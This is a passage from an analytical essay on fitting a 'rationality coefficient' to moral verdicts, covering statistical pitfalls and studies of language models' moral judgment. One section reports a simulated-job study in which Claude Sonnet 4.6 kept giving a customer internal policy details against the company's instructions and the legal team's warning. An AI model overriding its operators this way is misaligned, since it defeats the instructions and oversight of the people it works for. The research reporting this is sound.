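The scale problem doesn't change the order of the options, but the sign problem reverses it. As with the reformer and the majority, the model fits the verdicts equally well if β and every value change sign. Suppose a judge condemns theft 99 times in 100. We would usually conclude that theft is wrong and the judge nearly always sees this, but the verdicts are just as consistent with theft being good and the judge nearly always getting it wrong.

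Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty extends well beyond this formula. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, so the observer can't rule out any set of values without assumptions about the planner.

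Mindermann and Armstrong find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve such a surplus of explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so the reversed one is about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. For verdicts, one is that the judge has no values and just happens to give these answers. Another is that whatever the judge says is right by definition, so the judge has never made a mistake.

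They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to state which biases a person has and how strong each one is. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

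Mindermann and Armstrong connect their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. But people don't share all their normative assumptions. Psychologists have found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour, and people within one culture disagree about what counts as rational.

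In the Boltzmann model, the normative assumption is that β is positive. How strong this assumption is depends on what the values V represent. If V is a judge's own settled view, defined as the judge's average answer, β can hardly be negative, because V then reflects what the judge usually says. If V is the moral truth, a positive β means that people judge moral questions better than chance.

Almost everyone will rightly dismiss the reversed reading of theft, but they will do so because they are sure theft is wrong. That is another moral verdict, and the data have not confirmed it.

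A single assumption about the sign of β may not be enough, because a judge might be reliable about theft and thoroughly mistaken about the treatment of outsiders, making β positive on one topic and negative on the other. If the learner lets β differ between topics, and nothing connects the topics, it needs a separate assumption about the sign for each one. Shared features can connect them. Suppose the learner finds, from verdicts about theft and assault among neighbours, that suffering makes an act worse. If it assumes that suffering counts equally whoever suffers, a slaveholder's approval of flogging slaves will give a negative β for that topic. But the assumption that suffering counts equally is also a moral one, and the slaveholder would deny it.

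### Low coefficients from careful judges

Even if a researcher somehow knows the gaps and the sign, and no judge has been careless, the fitted β can still be much too low.

A researcher who pools people who disagree can underestimate the rationality coefficient β. Suppose half of a group believes a doctor may help a dying patient to end their life and half believes the opposite. Each person has a β of 2 and sees a gap of 1 between the act and the threshold, so each gives their usual verdict 88 percent of the time. The group as a whole approves half the time, and a model that assumes everyone sees the same gap of 1 in the same direction estimates β as 0, as if everyone answered at random. If the group is split 70 to 30 in favor, it approves 65 percent of the time and the estimated β is about 0.6, less than a third of the true value.

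For example, participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiment divided evenly over one pair of patients. Pooling their answers gives a product of only 0.12, although they mostly kept to their own choices.

Pooling judges also lowers the estimated β when they have the same values but differ in reliability. Suppose two verdicts differ in value by 1, and half the judges have a β of 4 and half a β of 0.5. The first group is right 98 percent of the time and the second 62 percent, for an overall rate of 80 percent. That gives a pooled β of 1.4, below the average of 2.25, because the logistic curve flattens at the top and a very high β adds little accuracy.

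If each person answers only once, no analysis can distinguish a group split evenly between two firm views from a group answering at random. Asking everyone the same question twice reveals the difference. Someone who gives the answer that matches their view 88 percent of the time will give the same answer both times about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone answering at random.

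The other cause is that the model omits something the judges consider. Suppose judges read how much pain each patient is in and how many years of life each would gain, but the researcher's model includes only the years. A judge with a β of 2 chooses between two patients whose gains in years differ in value by 1. If the patients are in equal pain, the judge picks the one who would gain more years 88 percent of the time. In most pairs their pain differs, which sometimes strengthens that patient's claim and sometimes weakens it. If the effect of pain on the log-odds follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.7, and is unrelated to the years, the judge picks that patient only about 80 percent of the time. The researcher then estimates β at about 1.4, which is 30 percent too low.

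The figure of 1.7 is useful because the random disturbance in the logistic formula is very similar to a bell curve with that spread. An omitted feature with the same spread doubles the variance, so the total spread grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, and the fitted β shrinks by the same factor. In general, if the omitted feature has spread s,

fitted β ≈ β / √(1 + (s / 1.7)²)

| Spread of the omitted feature | Fitted β when the true β is 2 |
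|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3.4 | 0.9 |

In logistic regression, unlike ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable shifts the estimated effects of the others even if it is unrelated to them. Mood explains this in *Logistic Regression* and warns against simply comparing estimates between groups, samples, periods or models with different variables. The problem arises even in randomised trials, where researchers assign treatment by chance, so it has no systematic connection with whatever they fail to record about the patients. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) calculates how far off the logistic estimate of the treatment's effect will be, using the resemblance between the logistic and bell curves. *Log Odds and Ends* says there is no single odds ratio, since each one depends on the data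 and the model.

A comparison of two groups of judges can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose nurses and members of the public are equally sensitive to years of life gained, but the nurses also take more account of pain. If the model omits pain, the nurses' estimated β will be lower. A researcher might conclude that nurses are worse at telling strong claims from weak ones, when they have considered something that the others neglected.

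If the researcher adds pain to the model, the nurses' β will go up even though the nurses haven't changed. But adding features doesn't always make β a better guide to judgment. If the judges were responding to the patients' accents, a model with a term for accent would also give them a higher β, and would count their prejudice as one of their values. Which features belong in V is a moral question, so the researcher can't settle it by comparing how well the models fit.

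### Finding the gap another way

To measure β, a researcher needs to know the value gaps from a source other than the verdicts being analysed. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this by calibration in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They give a person a known reward function, ask for choices that serve it, and find the β that makes those choices most probable. They then use that β to infer unknown rewards.

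The first test of this method used simulated people moving around a grid of coloured squares, with different rewards for different colours. The system fitted β to twenty answers, five for each of four known reward functions, and then inferred a new reward function from five more. When the simulated people often chose badly, the system did much better with the fitted β than with the usual default of 1, and nearly as well as a system given the true β.

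Setting β too high did far more damage than setting it too low. For example, suppose a learner hears five verdicts on whether one act is better than another by 1 or worse by 1. The judge's true β is 1, so each verdict is right 73 percent of the time and the majority will be wrong about one time in eight. If the learner assumes a β of 5, even a three-to-two majority gives odds of 148 to 1, so whenever the majority is wrong, the learner becomes over 99 percent sure of the wrong answer. If instead the true β is 5 and the learner assumes 1, the five verdicts will nearly always agree, which also gives odds of 148 to 1, but for the right answer.

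Ghosal and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a person never makes mistakes, the true values remain among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes. If the person makes a mistake, its probability under the true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the learner gives those values less and less probability. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same thing with four levels of skill, from random to expert. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared better than overestimating it, though the effect of a wrong β also depended on how much data the system had.

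Guessing β too low can do harm when a system chooses its own questions, because it uses β to decide which kind of answer to ask for. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, people were very good at comparing two routes and very bad at demonstrating one. The default β of 1 undervalued the comparisons, and the system did badly largely because it asked the wrong questions. A study with seven real people, who had to give demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls, also found that fitting β helped most when the system could choose what to ask. Similarly, giving every moral judge a low β only makes the model more cautious, but giving one judge a low β increases the influence of the others.

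Calibration also assumes that β carries over from the known values to the unknown ones. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people with systematic biases. When the simulated people were short-sighted, the fitted β was about the same across reward functions, and fitting β improved the results. When they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, the fitted β varied across reward functions, and fitting β didn't help.

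Ghosal and colleagues admit that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function in someone. The nearest equivalent in ethics is to give judges a rule, such as that the kidney goes to whoever will gain the most years of life, and count how often they misapply it. This would measure how well they read and do arithmetic. A judge without a rule has to weigh years of life against time spent waiting, and someone who applies the rule perfectly may still do that badly.

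Researchers could instead use moral cases whose answers nobody disputes, but these are poor for measuring β. Companies that pay people for judgments already use similar questions, which are good at catching people who aren't paying attention. In a large data set where workers said which of two people looked older in photographs, the organisers removed those who failed on pairs with a big difference in age. By the formula for Fisher information, a verdict gives the most information about β when βΔ is about 2.4, where the judge is right about 92 percent of the time. For a judge with a β of 2, that means a gap of 1.2. A verdict on a gap of 5 provides only about a hundredth as much information, because the judge would make a mistake once in 22,000 answers, and any mistake that did occur would probably be a slip. The most useful calibration cases in ethics are thus moderately difficult ones, about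 which people tend to disagree. Researchers would also need agreement on the size of the gap, and hardly anyone has an opinion about whether one wrong is 1.2 units worse than another.

Data can reveal more about β if V is a community's standard. For example, a hospital with a written points system for allocating organs has agreed values for both easy and difficult cases. Researchers could give its staff summaries of patients without the points and fit β to their answers. The result would measure how well the staff know and apply the hospital's policy, whether or not the policy is fair.

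Researchers can also measure values separately, to some extent. In magnitude estimation, people put numbers on the value of a nun or a thief, which gives estimates of the gaps in value that don't depend on the verdicts. But these are personal valuations, and a judge who thinks a thief's life counts as much as a nun's might reasonably ignore them when deciding whom to save. Response times are easier to collect. In the tilted-bar experiment that Xing analysed, a single answer provided 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time provided 0.035 bits about the size. However, speed also depends on how easily a person sees a difference, so a slow answer could mean a small gap or a judge who has trouble seeing a large one.

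The remaining approach is to assume that all the judges share the same values and differ only in β, as Shejole and colleagues do. If one judge picks the better of two options 88 percent of the time and another picks it 73 percent of the time, the first judge's β is twice the second's, however much the options differ in value. In the data set of photographs, which contains about 250,000 comparisons by 4,091 workers, their method put pairs of faces in the right order 79.21 percent of the time, against 79.01 percent for a model with one β for everybody. But when they added simulated spammers until 44 percent of the workers were spammers, the model with one β did much worse and theirs held up well.

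The assumption is reasonable for photographs because the people in them have real ages, which the researchers could use to check that the method gave better answers. Researchers have no comparable record for checking moral verdicts. If two judges have different values, this method will give a lower β to whichever is further from the ranking that the whole group's verdicts produce.

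## What a rationality coefficient says about moral competence

Suppose a researcher has settled on a unit and a sign, and has fitted a β to someone's verdicts on kidney transplants. A high β could reflect any of four qualities, so it does not by itself show skill at moral judgment, despite the name "rationality coefficient".

Response stability measures steadiness. Sharpness is how much the verdicts change when the case changes, for instance when one patient stands to gain five more years of life. Decisiveness is how close the probability of each verdict is to 0 or 1. Accuracy is how often the verdict is right. In the Boltzmann model, a higher β increases all four together.

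Real judges can have some of these qualities without the others. A judge who calls every act wrong is perfectly steady and decisive, but has no sharpness and is correct only when the act is wrong.

UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* in which the philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate verdicts, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. In the formula, a competent judge would give weight to the surprise party and none to the day. β multiplies all the weights equally, so it does not show whether they are the right ones.

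### The steady bigot and the careful doubter

Suppose a judge decides which of two patients gets a kidney, and only one of them is from the judge's own ethnic group. Belonging to that group adds 4 to a patient's log-odds of getting the kidney, and each unit of extra life adds 1. If the researcher includes both features and makes the weights add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the judge's β is 5. A fair-minded judge who responds only to extra life, at 2 per unit, has a β of 2, so by this measure the biased judge is two and a half times as rational.

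Suppose that V counts only extra life, that the two patients always differ by one unit, and that the patient who would gain more belongs to the judge's own group half the time. The bigot picks that patient 99 percent of the time when they belong to the group and 5 percent of the time when they don't, or 52 percent overall. The verdicts are the same as before, but β falls from 5 to 0.08 because the researcher changed V.

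The label on the scale can mislead in the same way. In Baron and Gürçay's Rasch analysis of sacrificial dilemmas, a person's "ability" is their tendency to give the utilitarian answer. They call this choice of direction arbitrary. If they had scored the answers the other way round, the model would have fitted just as well, and the people with the most "ability" would have been those most reluctant to sacrifice anyone.

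A careful judge can have the opposite problem to the bigot's. Suppose a doctor reads the notes on two patients and concludes that there is a 60 percent chance that A has the stronger claim. If the doctor expresses this doubt by choosing A in 60 percent of such cases, the doctor will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Someone who always chose A would be right 60 percent of the time. So when a judge must pick one option, varying the answer to express doubt reduces accuracy, and a low β is a fair criticism of the judge.

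But instead of picking either option, the doctor may want to refer the case to a committee or find out how long each patient has waited. The two-option formula has no place for these responses. Suppose the doctor has a β of 2, the gap is always 1, and the doctor refers four cases in ten. If the researcher counts each referral as half a verdict for each option, the fitted β falls to about 1. If the referred cases are the ones the doctor was most likely to get wrong, the referrals show good judgment, yet they lower the fitted β.

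### Firm verdicts from language models

Huang's study of yes-no bias in language models also offers a way to measure decisiveness separately from sensitivity to wording. It uses twenty established dilemmas about sacrificing people, failing to act, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each, one option does the most good but harms someone or breaks a rule, and the other follows the rule. The ten models, run with different amounts of reasoning to give the 23 configurations, answered 1,353,104 questions, each in a new conversation. The main analysis covers eighteen dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary care.

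Huang first had each model rate the acceptability of the two courses in separate conversations, using 24 combinations of scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), wording and direction. Huang then converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and defined the model's stance, θ, as the average rating for the cost-benefit course minus the average for the rule course, so θ runs from −1 to 1. The stance serves as the value gap, and because it comes from ratings, it does not depend on the yes-or-no verdicts that Huang wanted to explain.

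Huang then asked for the verdicts in pairs of questions that posed the same decision with one detail reversed, such as whether "yes" meant the cost-benefit course. The fitted formula is

P(cost-benefit verdict) = σ((θ ± m) / s)

with the plus sign when the detail favours the cost-benefit course and the minus sign when it favours the rule. The number m is the model's susceptibility to framing, measured as a shift in stance. The number s sets how wide a range of stances produces mixed answers. It is a temperature, so 1/s plays the part of β, and a small s means decisive verdicts. The table shows the two probabilities in a pair when m is 0.1.

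| Stance θ | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.65 and 0.55 |
| 0.8 | both above 0.999 | 0.86 and 0.80 |

Framing, like any constant bias, affects verdicts most in close cases. A decisive model can therefore look unaffected by wording just because the test contains few dilemmas that are close for it.

Huang found three explanations for configurations whose average framing effect was near zero. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the answer word still had little effect on it (m was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit implies a large pull toward "no" and a pull toward whichever option came first. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had an s of 0.03, so its verdicts were too firm to show much about m.

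Across the configurations, s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, which corresponds to a β between about 33 and 1. This variation does not come from sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks among likely words, because Huang kept that setting at 1 throughout. Huang also checked this in two models with published weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, by comparing how often each gave an answer with the probability the network had assigned to it. The effective sampling temperature was 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron, while s was between 0.27 and 0.30 for both. Turning on reasoning cut s from 0.270 to 0.145 in Qwen and from 0.295 to 0.129 in Nemotron without changing the sampling step, so reasoning had changed how steeply the network's own probabilities followed its stance.

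This means the verdicts became firmer, but it is no evidence that they became better, because the formula doesn't include a right answer. At a stance of 0.2, the change in Qwen's s raises the probability of a cost-benefit verdict from 68 to 80 percent. That makes the model 12 percentage points more accurate if the cost-benefit verdict is right and 12 points less accurate if it is wrong.

On other measures, the two models changed differently with reasoning on. Qwen's ratings became much more consistent across formats, with the spread between them falling from 0.40 to 0.18. Nemotron's ratings stayed about as inconsistent as before, and its biases toward particular answers grew, even though its s fell by more than Qwen's.

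A model can hold an unusual view firmly. On a dilemma labelled "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash's stance was 0.99 in favour of the cost-benefit course and barely changed between rating formats, while all the other 22 configurations leaned the other way. If the dilemma has a right answer, either Gemini 3 Flash or the other 22 are wrong, and a low s for either wouldn't help show which.

Decisiveness also depends on how the question is asked. When Huang recast the questions for GPT-5.6 Luna in a different style, the s estimated from the order of the options rose from 0.23 to 0.38, so β fell from 4.3 to 2.6, although the model and the dilemmas stayed the same. Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because a rating of 0.2 may mean different things from different models. Huang says that coherent answers don't establish a shared unit across models or moral competence.

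### Tests of competence

The Defining Issues Test has been the dominant measure of moral development in people. It is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to applying abstract principles. Respondents read six stories and rank statements typical of different stages by how much they matter to the decision in each story. *Stages of moral judgment development* applied item response theory, the family of test models that includes the Rasch model, to 55,319 sets of answers. The order of the stages matched the theory, although the same stage was harder in some stories than in others. The result is compatible with a single dimension of moral development.

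That supports the test as a scale, but it doesn't show that the top of the scale is moral competence, because the choice of which end to call the top came from Kohlberg's theory in advance. A person who ranks principles above rules scores higher whether or not they apply the principles well.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) put six classic dilemmas to 13 language models and had other language models assign each of more than 600 responses to a stage of moral development. The grading models placed 86 percent of the responses in the two highest stages, compared with about 20 percent of human responses. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and each model was extremely consistent. Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers, which they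 call moral ventriloquism.

The uniformity is weak evidence for that, because a person with a settled outlook might also argue from principles in every dilemma, and two different arguments can both belong to stage 5. Several models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of lower stages. This mismatch is better evidence, because reasons that don't fit a choice probably didn't produce it.

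Most research on language models has paid more attention to verdicts than to reasons. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025. Three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of a crowd. Only 41 percent tested consistency, and 39 percent assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the reasons a model gave were the actual basis for its verdict. Snoswell and colleagues think that most complex moral questions have no single correct answer, and propose evaluating reasonableness instead: verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate justifications, consistency across similar cases, and understandable mistakes. Of these four, β can give direct evidence only about consistency.

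Nearly all the evaluations also used cases in which somebody had already picked out the facts that matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested models without this help, asking them to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. About 590 people then compared pairs of responses on each of the five tasks, without knowing that some came from machines.

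On twelve published cases, the six models, from 2024 and early 2025, did at least as well as lay people on every task. On twelve new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail, several did worse. For example, in identifying the relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses beat a lay person's about 53 percent of the time on the published cases and about 41 percent on the new ones. A β fitted only to verdicts on cases without irrelevant detail would not reveal this weakness.

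Kilov and colleagues scored the responses with a Bradley-Terry model, treating moral skill as the value V and the raters as the noisy judges. The scores are therefore only as reliable as the raters. Professional philosophers scored no higher than lay people in the new cases, which could mean that lay people reason just as well about everyday problems, or that lay raters can't recognise better reasoning.

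Expert marking avoids that difficulty but has others. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) assesses the process of moral reasoning as well as its outcome, using criteria that philosophers wrote for each dilemma. Models' performance in mathematics, coding and science did not predict their performance in moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the *MoReBench* scores are too low, because an open-ended answer need not mention every consideration the model knows about. They asked models to write marking criteria for the dilemmas. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' criteria covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' criteria, whereas their open-ended answers had scored 68 to 72 percent.

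This is strong evidence that the models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence about how well they weigh them. Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, covered 86 percent when listing criteria but scored 54 percent in open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations and organising them into a sound conclusion are different tasks, and their results don't establish whether a model's verdict follows from the considerations it lists.

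### Competence without an answer key

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to measure part of competence without taking sides on moral questions. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a customer asked about a financial company's data policy, but the model had instructions to send people to a web page instead of answering. The researchers rewrote each scenario five ways without changing anything relevant, and raised the stakes in five steps. They also made versions in which everyone involved wanted the same outcome and the relevant authority permitted it.

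The score combines stability across rewordings, monotonicity (the verdict may change as the stakes rise but shouldn't swing back and forth), decisiveness, and choosing the option everyone wants when there is one. If p is the probability of a given verdict, decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × average of p × (1 − p)

which is 0 for a coin toss, 0.58 for a judge who gives the same verdict 88 percent of the time, and 1 for one who always does.

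Decisiveness was not a reliable sign of good judgment. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a decisiveness of 1.0 because it practically always told the customer what they wanted to know. But in the versions where everyone agreed on what to do, it chose the agreed option only about 72 percent of the time. It insisted on giving details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online. GPT-5.4 was erratic in the ambiguous versions but chose correctly every time when everyone agreed. Fitting β to the ambiguous versions would have given Claude a much higher value than GPT.

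By design, the score doesn't depend on which defensible policy a model adopts. In that scenario, Kimi K2.6 usually followed the company's instructions and Claude usually didn't, but their overall scores were almost the same. A model can also score high while responding little to the stakes. In a scenario about a chemical leak, several models did what an engineer asked at every level of danger, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nearby school, and scored close to 1. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to maximise the score might encourage rigid rule-following. Training for a high β would carry the same risk, and β, unlike the score, doesn't measure whether the model gives way when everyone agrees that it should.

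### Weighting judges by β

Anyone combining several judges' verdicts might want to give more weight to judges with a higher β. The Boltzmann model does this automatically, since a verdict shifts the odds further when β is higher. This weighting is right if β measures accuracy, but a β fitted to the verdicts measures how well they agree with the model's own value function V.

Suppose five judges decide which patient in each of many pairs should get a kidney. The learner assumes that the two patients' claims always differ in strength by one unit, so it only has to work out which claim is stronger. In half the pairs, both patients are the judges' compatriots, and the judges all hold the same view. In the other half, one patient is a foreigner who would gain more from the kidney than the compatriot. Three judges still favour the compatriot, and two favour the foreigner. Each judge follows their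 own view 88 percent of the time.

The learner begins by counting all five equally, so it sides with the three on the mixed pairs. By that ranking, the three are right 88 percent of the time on both kinds of pairs, which gives them a β of 2. The two are right 88 percent of the time on pairs of compatriots and 12 percent of the time on mixed pairs, which averages to 50 percent and gives them a β of 0. The learner then ignores the two, even on pairs of compatriots, which they judge as well as the three do.

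| Standard for scoring the judges | β of the three | β of the two | Result on mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own ranking | 2 | 0 | The compatriot wins, with the two ignored |
| Pairs of compatriots only | 2 | 2 | The compatriot wins by three to two |
| A ruling that nationality is irrelevant | 0 | 2 | The foreigner wins, with the three ignored |

The verdicts are identical in every row, so the choice of standard determines whose opinion counts. Scoring the judges on cases nobody disputes removes the circularity, but here it doesn't resolve the dispute. It also assumes that judges who are reliable on easy cases are also reliable on hard ones.

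Reliable judgment on some moral questions may not carry over to others. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues from Condorcet's jury theorem that crowds deserve more trust on uncontroversial cases than on trolley problems, where ordinary people can't be expected to judge reliably. It also discusses Delphi, an early AI system trained on people's judgments of relatively uncontroversial cases. Delphi called genocide wrong but changed its verdict to "okay" if the genocide created jobs.

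Some outside standards need only modest moral assumptions. A researcher can give less weight to judges who contradict themselves when a question is reworded, or who choose an option that everyone affected would reject. These checks can expose a bad judge, but the steady bigot would pass them. To catch the bigot, the researcher would have to swap the patients' ethnic groups and treat any change of verdict as a mistake. That is a good test, but the researcher must first decide that ethnicity is irrelevant, which cannot be inferred from β.

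### What the coefficient is good for

β is most useful for comparing a judge with the same judge under other conditions. Suppose a doctor's fitted weights have all halved by the end of a shift, with their proportions unchanged. Tiredness would produce this pattern if it made the doctor's answers noisier without changing their values. If the weight on waiting time had instead risen while the weight on years of life fell, the doctor would be applying a different standard, and a single β would hide the change. Separate ratings of the patients at both times, like those Huang collected from the models, would help to confirm that the doctor's values had stayed the same.

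Researchers also have to make sure that the condition they meant to change did change, and that nothing else did. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5 percent of the calls that requested a low amount, so the low-reasoning and no-reasoning conditions were nearly identical. Huang also collected that model's maximum-reasoning answers about two weeks after the others, and its behaviour had drifted in the meantime, so comparing them with the others mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of the drift.

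β can also reveal carelessness. Suppose each person answers twenty easy questions in which the better option is 2 units ahead. A judge with a β of 2 gets each one right 98 percent of the time, while someone clicking at random gets half of them right. If the researcher excludes anyone with fewer than 17 right answers, about one random clicker in 800 will slip through, and the rule will wrongly exclude about one careful judge in 2,500. Varying the position of the better option is essential, because some people always press the same button. Kilov and colleagues removed two such raters from their first experiment and eleven from their second. Their attention check asked people to choose the second of two options, so anyone who always chose the second would have passed it.

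Finally, researchers can use β to compare judges on cases with agreed answers. Suppose two trainees assess the same pairs of patients, all about equally difficult, after an experienced committee has unanimously decided each case. One trainee matches the committee 95 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, so the first trainee's β is about twice the second's. The comparison measures how well each trainee applies the committee's standards. The second trainee might have disagreed because of something in the notes that the committee overlooked, so somebody should read the reasons behind the mismatches before deciding who needs more training.
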